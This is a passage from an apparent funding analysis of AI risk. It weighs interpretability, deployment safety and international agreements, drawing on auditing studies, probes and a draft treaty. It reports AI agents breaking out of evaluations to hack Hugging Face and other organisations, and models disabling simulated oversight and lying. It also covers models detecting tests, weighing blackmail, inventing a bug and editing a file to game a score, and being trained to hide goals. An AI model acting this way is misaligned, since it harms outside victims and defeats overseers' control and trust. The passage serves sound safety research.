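The MIT survey didn't cover when in a model's life a failure would begin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more helpful on these stages, although it assigns no weights. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and reports that the evidence on them is uneven. Researchers have solid data on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, where an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, theory and laboratory experiments.

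In some of those experiments, which concern hidden aims, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations. A problem that forms in training may therefore pass through testing unnoticed, which suggests placing much of the weight for hidden aims on the developer's internal use and on public release. Misuse belongs mostly under public release and open weights, where most of the potential misusers are.

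The Report described loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. But its evidence ended before December 2025, and within months there were real cases to compare with that judgement.

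### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Agents in the evaluation acted on the open internet without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and thought their main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

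The harm clearly began in testing, but its cause is open to dispute. In a September report quoted by Hindustan Times, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned that today's training can give agents goals nobody chose for them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now come together outside the laboratory. On that reading, the failure began in training.

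One could also call it an accident. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, and the barriers around the test failed to contain them. The agents used unauthorised means to pursue a good score, which is roughly what the test rewarded. A funder can leave the classification unsettled by entering half of the case under hidden aims and half under accidents, then checking whether moving it entirely to one row would change the budget.

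Whether the case counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The case falls short of the Report's definition because people eventually stopped the attack. The UN panel uses a lower threshold, under which control is lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It noted that stopping one attack does not ensure that people can stop the next.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. These cases fit most easily under accidents in testing, though a model that continues into a real company's systems also raises questions about its training.

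In the third case, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced at the UN General Assembly that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* calls it the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency. Where the case belongs on the map depends on what the agent was doing at the time. The remedy is better isolation of the developer's own systems if the agent escaped from a training run or a test, or better monitoring of released products if a customer had set it to work.

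Someone mapping possible failures in 2025 might reasonably have assigned 60 of 100 points to public release and 5 to testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are a good reason to give testing more. Models at both companies harmed outsiders before or apart from any public use, so safeguards on the released products could not have prevented the harm.

They also complicate the argument for deployment safety, because each evaluation of dangerous capabilities gives a capable model a hazardous task. A funder who pays for twice as many hacking tests without paying for secure places to run them could increase the risk of failures during testing. The grant to the testing organisation should probably cover the cost of isolation, and the funder should ask who watches the agents during each test.

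### How much an incident record can show

None of these incidents came near a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but that doesn't justify giving the catastrophic squares little weight.

Suppose the MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is right and the risk is constant over the five years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the first three is then 0.785 to the power of 3/5, or about 86%. If the true five-year risk is ten times smaller, at 2.15%, the chance is about 99%. A funder who initially thought the two figures equally likely, and then saw three years without a catastrophe, should move only from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favour of the lower one. The risk probably isn't constant, and if it grows with the models' capabilities, those three years are even weaker evidence for the lower figure.

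The record is also more complete for some squares than for others. Developers hold most of the logs, and a failure is more likely to become public when it has an outside victim who notices. Even then, disclosure can take months. Anthropic's came more than three months after the earliest of its cases, and Albanese's announcement came about three months after the intrusion. Hacking is prominent among the known incidents partly because developers ask agents to hack in tests and record what they do. They don't run tests that release a pathogen, so the absence of such accidents is weak evidence that biological risk is low.

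Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report in July warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" and adds that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

Incidents are more useful for finding paths to failure than for estimating how bad the worst outcomes could be. Since July, for example, it has been hard to argue that hundreds of agents would not join an attack nobody had asked for. A funder can therefore use incidents to add squares and move weight between stages, while basing the weight of the largest harms mainly on arguments about capabilities and on expert judgement, even though both may be poor.

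### Three failure worlds

Twenty-five squares are too many for dividing a budget among three kinds of work, so the five causes can be combined into three broad failure worlds. In each world, the serious failure comes mainly from one source.

- World A is failure inside the model. The system has hidden misaligned aims, and its developers don't discover them in time.
- World B is competition and spread. Rivals cut corners, or a dangerous model reaches people whom no developer or government can supervise.
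- World C is misuse and accidents in use. People turn a model to harmful ends, or it fails without any hidden aim, including in tests and inside the developer.

With the illustrative weights from the survey, world A has 22 points, world B has 36 (21 + 15) and world C has 42 (27 + 15). If the total risk is 500 basis points, the worlds account for 110, 180 and 210 basis points respectively. The boundaries between them are imprecise, and if incidents like the one at Hugging Face result from hidden aims, some of world C's weight belongs in world A.

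The matrix below records how each kind of work could reduce the risk in each world, leaving aside how much it would achieve.

| Kind of work | World A: failure inside the model | World B: competition and spread | World C: misuse and accidents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Directly, by finding the aim in the model's computations | Not at all | Indirectly, by supplying probes for monitoring |
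| International agreements | Indirectly, by requiring checks or allowing time for them | Directly, by limiting what rivals do and release | Indirectly, through common rules and incident reporting |
| Deployment safety | Indirectly, by catching harmful actions without finding the aim | Indirectly before the weights spread, and not at all afterwards | Directly, through testing, safeguards and response |

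"Directly" means the work acts on the cause or blocks the harm itself. "Indirectly" means somebody else must first use the result. For instance, an agreement that requires checks for hidden aims achieves nothing in world A unless somebody has invented a check that works.

Several entries are debatable. A reliable method of reading a model's aims might one day help inspectors verify an agreement, which would change interpretability's entry from "not at all" to "indirectly". Deployment safety might deserve "directly" in world A if monitoring could stop every harmful action, whatever the aim behind it, but that is harder to believe when models can recognise tests. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an agreement that works indirectly in world C, because it could help contain an accident but doesn't oblige either country to prevent one.

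Deployment safety is the tool for catching disobedient agents. On the illustrative weights, it directly applies to world C, which accounts for 42% of the risk, fairly close to the foundation's guess of 50%. Interpretability directly applies to 22% of the risk, or 64% if its indirect contribution in world C counts in full. That contribution shouldn't count in full, because a probe used only in the laboratory prevents no misuse. The foundation could use 22% as the low estimate and 64% as the high one, as long as it doesn't apply the same discount again when accounting for adoption.

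## Estimating what interpretability research buys

According to the failure map, interpretability could address between 22% and 64% of the risk. How much of that risk it removes depends on whether researchers can use it to find dangers inside a model that they would otherwise have missed, and on whether the developer then acts on them.

### From a finding to less risk

The most ambitious use of interpretability is to detect a model's hidden aims by examining its computations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to an MRI scan, a check-up with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power. Interpretability can help with an audit before release even if it is less reliable than this, because auditors can confirm a good lead with ordinary tests.

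Interpretability could also explain failures after they happen. For example, a record of the internal computations of the agents that broke into Hugging Face might help settle whether they had a misaligned goal. The most direct way to use interpretability for safety, though, is to monitor a running model with probes.

Developers could also use findings to improve training, by locating the source of a bad behaviour and training it away. This can backfire. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that capable models may learn to encode information in forms that the tools cannot read.

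Finally, regulators could use interpretability findings as evidence. Amodei thinks it is too early for a law that requires companies to examine their models' internals, because nobody knows what it should specify. He would instead require companies to disclose how they test models before release, including any use of interpretability.

### How researchers read a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as several thousand harmful and harmless requests. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers must already know what they want to detect.

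Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would make the 30 million about 3% of the total.

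Circuit tracing tracks how features activate one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can check the explanation by strengthening or suppressing a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

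Circuit tracing takes a lot of computing, and its explanations can be wrong even when they fit the evidence. Barez and colleagues note that preparing one current method for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and that frontier models are far larger. They also describe a 2023 explanation of how small networks learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and in 2025 a third team showed that both earlier explanations were incomplete.

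### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers rarely know what aims a model has, so they test their tools on models with a planted aim. In the best-known case, from 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave those recipes higher scores. It concealed its objective from users. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, some with access to its internals and others only through conversation.

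*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted objective. Amodei adds that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had proved a good alternative, because the training data were easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The audit therefore shows that determined investigators can find a planted objective, but not how much interpretability contributed.

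*AuditBench* measured that contribution directly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained each model not to confess to its behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

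With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which did not examine the target model's internals, it succeeded in 58.0%. The tool used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, which sometimes drew out information that the target withheld in conversation. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The results for interpretability depended on how the model was trained. Among models that had learned their secret behaviour from documents and had lighter training against confessing it, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Where the training against confession was stronger, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, partly because agents wasted time on false leads. In other cases, agents used a tool to find relevant evidence, such as features for programming problems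 in a model that cheated on coding tests, but drew the wrong conclusion.

These results favour funding better questioning over better interpretability, but the advantage of questioning also shrank on models that were harder to audit. When a model had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no questioning or interpretability tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. If models with real hidden aims resemble these, auditors currently have no good method for finding those aims.

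Real aims might be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas an aim that emerged during ordinary training could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar test, also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

Another test was more favourable. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in *Activation Oracles* (2025) it beat every other interpretability tool at extracting secrets. But the researchers wrote questions for each type of secret and reported the better of two. An auditor who doesn't know what the secret is about can't do that. This may be why oracles lost to the best questioning methods in *AuditBench*, though they were among the stronger interpretability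 tools.

### When a simple probe wins

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test in 2025. The team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors to recognize harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with new jailbreaks. Some test examples only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

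Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar material but clearly worse on the new tests, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders helped the team notice that some of the data had misleading formatting, though Smith and colleagues thought they could have found this in other ways. They decided to give basic autoencoder research lower priority and speculated that the field had overinvested in it.

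Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple alternatives matched autoencoders in several cases where the autoencoders had seemed successful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial case where those features were known.

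Marks objected that the DeepMind test could not show what was wrong with autoencoders. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a probe at sorting requests, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the distinction it has to make. He expects interpretability to be most useful where such examples are hard to get. For instance, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes may give the same answers in all the available data. A reader doubted that this would happen often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that many disappointments had changed the team's mind, and that it should not be so hard to find a use for useful tools.

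They also disagree about what counts as interpretability. Marks excludes probes that only sort requests, because they explain nothing. On his definition, the DeepMind result is bad news for the whole field. A funder whose interpretability budget covers inventing probes can take it as good news for that work and bad news for autoencoders. Either way, "interpretability" is too broad a category for a single estimate.

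### Words a model has not said

The strongest recent results come from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J. If h stands for the activations and W for the table with which the model itself turns its final layer into words, then

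word scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" is a rescaling step. The words with the highest scores give a rough description of what the model is working on.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs the model then stated in its written reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

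The researchers next removed the activation patterns for about 30 words related to testing. The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In most of the other runs it refused on ethical grounds. Removing the patterns also changes the model, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often it would blackmail people in real use. Still, an auditor who saw only the earlier result of zero would have been too reassured.

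The same paper also applies the lens to the 2025 model with the hidden objective. Even on harmless prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25, but they never did for a normal version of the model. In a second model, trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. Later safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it.

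The researchers knew the secrets when they chose which words to count, so these results look better than those of a blind audit would. An auditor who didn't know the secrets would have seen "reward" in a list of mostly dull words like "chat" and "assistant", where it would have been a good lead but easy to overlook.

Developers have also begun to apply such tools to commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report released with the model) discusses an audit in which the model ignored fabricated search results. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" as the model read them, which suggests it ignored them because it had recognised a trick. Gurnee and colleagues also examined transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before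 either word appeared in the model's own text. In another, the model edited a file to improve its performance score while the lens showed "manipulation".

An auditor who read those transcripts in full could have caught the invented bug and the edited file without the lens. The lens helped explain the behaviour, but the cases don't show whether it would have changed the decision to release the model or how often it would raise suspicion about an honest model. It also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not pass through the activations it reads.

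### The argument over reliability

Amodei wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years, but fears that powerful systems will arrive first. The published tests are some way from the 2027 goal, although *AuditBench* used a fairly small model as its investigator and did not include the Jacobian lens.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once hoped that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people with this hope apply a double standard. They rightly say that a deceptive model could fake its answers, but forget that the tools for reading its internals are also deeply flawed. The hardest problem is proving that a model is not deceptive, because researchers who find no deception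 may have missed it.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than 20–50% of the part of a model it addressed, and those parts were tiny.

A tool can miss a lot and still be worth funding, as Nanda emphasises. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit catches 60% of such aims without false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%. The developer still should not treat the model as safe, but its estimate of the risk has more than halved. The calculation fails if the models with the most dangerous aims are also the best at avoiding detection.

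Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. *AuditBench* and the DeepMind experiments give his view considerable support. The blackmail experiment is harder to fit with it, since the researchers exposed a tendency that ordinary testing had not revealed. Even there, Nanda suggests that researchers might instead edit the model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested.

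The best reply to Segerie is that experiments may overstate the value of methods that don't examine a model's internals. A commenter responding to Nanda argued that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly and honest than researchers put into a test model, so the commercial model's answers may reveal less. If so, internal evidence could become more valuable as models get better at presenting themselves. This is plausible, but the *AuditBench* models with the strongest training against confession were also harder to audit with interpretability.

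*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how DeepMind's team responded to its disappointments by moving away from complete reverse-engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering did better than complex methods.

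Critics worry about what this leaves out. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers compete with simple methods on a metric, work that improves the metric displaces work that improves understanding. Both objections are reasonable, but they are better arguments for a modest basic science budget than for continuing with any particular tool that has repeatedly performed worse than a probe.

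### Could the findings speed up AI?

Understanding how a model reasons may help developers make it reason better. Gurnee and colleagues show how quickly a finding can become a training method. They concluded that a model reasons with words it might later say, so they trained one to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for its reflections. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Their aim was better conduct, but a developer could presumably try the same approach to improve planning or persistence.

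Interpretability could also speed up adoption. Amodei notes that lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, and says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage. Interpretability research may also help attackers. Barez and colleagues point out that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests could help people with access to the model avoid triggering the refusal.

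They reply that openness also lets outsiders check results and find failures, so researchers should delay or withhold particular details rather than stop publishing. The field's poor record also offers some reassurance, because tools that struggle to beat a linear probe at spotting harmful requests are unlikely to transform how companies build models. But the risk of speeding up AI grows as the tools become more useful, so a funder who expects a breakthrough should also expect it to speed up AI more.

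A probe that detects deception has few uses in making a model more capable, whereas a general account of how models reason has many. A funder can reasonably ask applicants who want to develop such an account how they will decide what to publish.

### The next $10 million

At $500,000 per researcher per year, $10 million pays for ten researchers for two years. Suppose they are trying to develop a method that developers can use to both audit and monitor models. The values below are illustrative, and the last column shows how the result changes when one factor moves across its range and the others stay fixed.

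| Factor | Value | Basis points left | Plausible range | Final result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 basis points that the work touches | 40% | 200 | 22–64% | 0.055–0.16 |
| Fraction of that share removed if the work succeeds | 10% | 20 | 1–20% | 0.01–0.2 |
| Chance that the extra money tips the work into success | 2% | 0.4 | 0.5–5% | 0.025–0.25 |
| Chance that developers adopt the result | 50% | 0.2 | 25–80% | 0.05–0.16 |
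| Chance that no one else would have paid | 50% | 0.1 | 30–80% | 0.06–0.16 |

The grant reduces the risk by an expected 0.1 basis points, at a cost of $100 million per basis point. A 1% chance that the findings raise the risk by 2 basis points would cut the expected reduction to 0.08 basis points.

The 40% is the 22 points for failures inside the model plus 18 of the 42 points for misuse and accidents, where probes can help with monitoring. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, estimates that the field has hundreds of researchers. If 300 people have a 60% chance of developing the method in time, every ten contribute an average of 2 percentage points. Ten more would add less than that if returns are diminishing, and more if they work on something important that the others have neglected.

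To adopt the tool, a developer must run it and be willing to delay or retrain a model because of a pattern in its activations, perhaps before the model has done anything wrong. The developers most likely to miss a model's hidden aim may also be the least likely to look for one.

The fraction of risk removed is the weakest factor, with the widest range and almost all its evidence coming from planted aims. It should include only the risk that other methods would miss. Suppose that by the time the tool is ready, behavioural tests catch 60 of every 100 hidden aims that get past today's checks, and the tool would catch 50 on its own. If their misses are independent, the tool finds 20 of the 40 aims that the behavioural tests miss, which removes another 20% of the risk. If it finds only aims that the behavioural tests also find, it removes no further risk. The 10% estimate is halfway between these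 two cases. An experiment that measured the overlap on realistic models would improve it more than another demonstration that a tool can find a planted secret.

### What outside funders can add

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already employ interpretability teams, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to expand its own. A foundation that pays for another team to do similar work on smaller models may add little.

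Outsiders have less reason to protect a favourite method or a product launch. They can repeat experiments, compare tools with cheap alternatives and publish disappointing results, although developers sometimes do this too, as DeepMind did. Amodei thinks interpretability suits universities and independent researchers because much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. Mixed groups can also do useful work. For *AuditBench*, Anthropic staff worked with members of the company's fellowship programme, the MATS training programme and the University of Freiburg, and they released the models for others to use. Outside groups can also reproduce published work, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* did with a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

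DeepMind's turn towards practical work may also leave more room for foundations to fund basic science, since a company that expects measurable results is less likely to pay for it. Foundation grants would then be more likely to support work that no one else would have funded, though basic science projects are probably less likely to succeed in any given year.

Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment to estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money. A funder could apply this advice by requiring a blind comparison with the best behavioural method and asking researchers to state how much of the model they examined. A regulator could rely on a claim like "no sign of deception in the tenth of the connections that mattered most", even though it is less impressive than "no deception". An inexpensive first grant would pay an independent group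 to run the Jacobian lens on the *AuditBench* models, with investigators who don't know which words to look for.

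## Estimating what work on international agreements buys

A developer can adopt an interpretability tool without waiting for others, but an international agreement reduces risk only if several governments join and comply. A foundation can pay only for preparation, so it should estimate how much a grant would change the chance or quality of an agreement. That change is worth far less than the agreement itself.

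### What a grant can pay for

Verification research is the closest to ordinary engineering. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them. These mechanisms are changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that make it easier to check how people use the chips. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the example of a chip that can prove its location, which would make smuggling harder to hide.

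A small team can draft an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wrote a full text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

Unofficial talks let experts from rival countries try out ideas without committing their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than six years passed before the Chinese and American governments agreed to an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, so a two-year grant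 may end before it produces results.

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands matter because of their place in the chip supply chain and because they could act as neutral inspectors. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on middle powers in 2026 through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

Public advocacy aims to make governments want an agreement. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens estimates that spending on getting safety policies adopted is less than a tenth of spending on research. The review also cites an estimate of three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Advocacy is therefore neglected, but some funders may have avoided it because they fear a backlash.

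### A chain of six conditions

An agreement lowers the risk only if six things all happen. The states involved must want it, their negotiators must settle on terms, and each country must ratify them. Inspectors must then be able to check compliance, violations must cost the violator something, and the agreement must bind the companies and countries that could cause the harm. Each condition may be fairly likely even though all six together are not:

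| Chance of each condition | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

The table treats the conditions as independent. In practice, a single event could make all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI accident that frightens governments into cooperating, after which each condition has a 90% chance. Without the accident, each has a 52.5% chance. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.525⁶, or about 12%, instead of 4.7%.

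A funder can avoid this mistake by estimating each condition assuming the earlier ones have been met, as with the five factors. If the United States and China both wanted an agreement enough to settle its terms, ratification would probably be much more likely than it looks today. But meeting some conditions can make others less likely. Strict terms and intrusive inspections make an agreement more useful but may discourage countries from joining, so the version that is easiest to ratify could achieve the least.

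Simpler agreements don't have to meet all of the conditions. For example, two governments can open a hotline without ratifying anything, though a hotline would prevent fewer disasters than a limit on training.

### How often treaties work

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that gave enough detail. Those studies covered 53 treaties.

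Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their signatories intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average. Child labour even increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since breaking them has few consequences.

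Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This should concern funders of AI verification, because most of the technical research is about detecting violations, and detection may achieve little if nobody is willing to punish the violator.

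Smaller groups of countries also seemed to do better. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five and suggests that they may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement led by the United States and China, but the review covered only treaties between three or more countries, which excludes the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

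The review measured average effects, not the share of treaties that worked, so a funder can't put its results straight into the chain as a probability. In some areas, the lack of a significant effect may also reflect a lack of good studies. The review is still a good reason to be pessimistic about an AI agreement that has no penalties.

### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone

The average may hide some successes. *Our WMD treaties are working* argues that international agreements have curbed both the spread and the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

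The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes 13 attempts to measure the treaty's effect. Six linked it to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

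The most advanced of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared treaty members with non-members that otherwise looked very similar. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member.

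The treaty may not have caused the whole difference. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses little by joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this, but no statistical model can fully measure what governments want, because those that want nuclear weapons have strong reasons to hide it.

Even if the figures are right, an AI agreement that worked equally well might not be enough. If five states could each build a dangerous system and the same annual rates applied, the chance that at least one would try within ten years would be 97% without an agreement and still 44% with one. The world has survived several new nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could not risk even one superintelligence built in breach of an agreement.

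The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for inspecting industry. Its members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. But a country that has given up chemical weapons has little use for a nerve gas factory, whereas the same data centre can switch from training a dangerous model to running a hospital's software within a week.

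The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that didn't join. AI chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, so similar trade restrictions might work for AI. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while an AI company has nothing comparable to sell in place of a more capable model.

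### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while allowing people to keep using existing AI. It measures each training run by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
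| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would apply to models that were already common in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

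Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to register such groups and move them to these facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

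That protection would weaken as training methods improved. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to 16 ÷ 27, or less than one chip, to give the same protection. The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

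The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council where each had a veto. They would encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would deny chips to those that refused. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the response could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. Wide membership matters because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

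Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but conceded that the political will was missing. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. They also warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as limit training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on trained models, so a limit on future training would not have stopped them.

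### Checking chips and data centres

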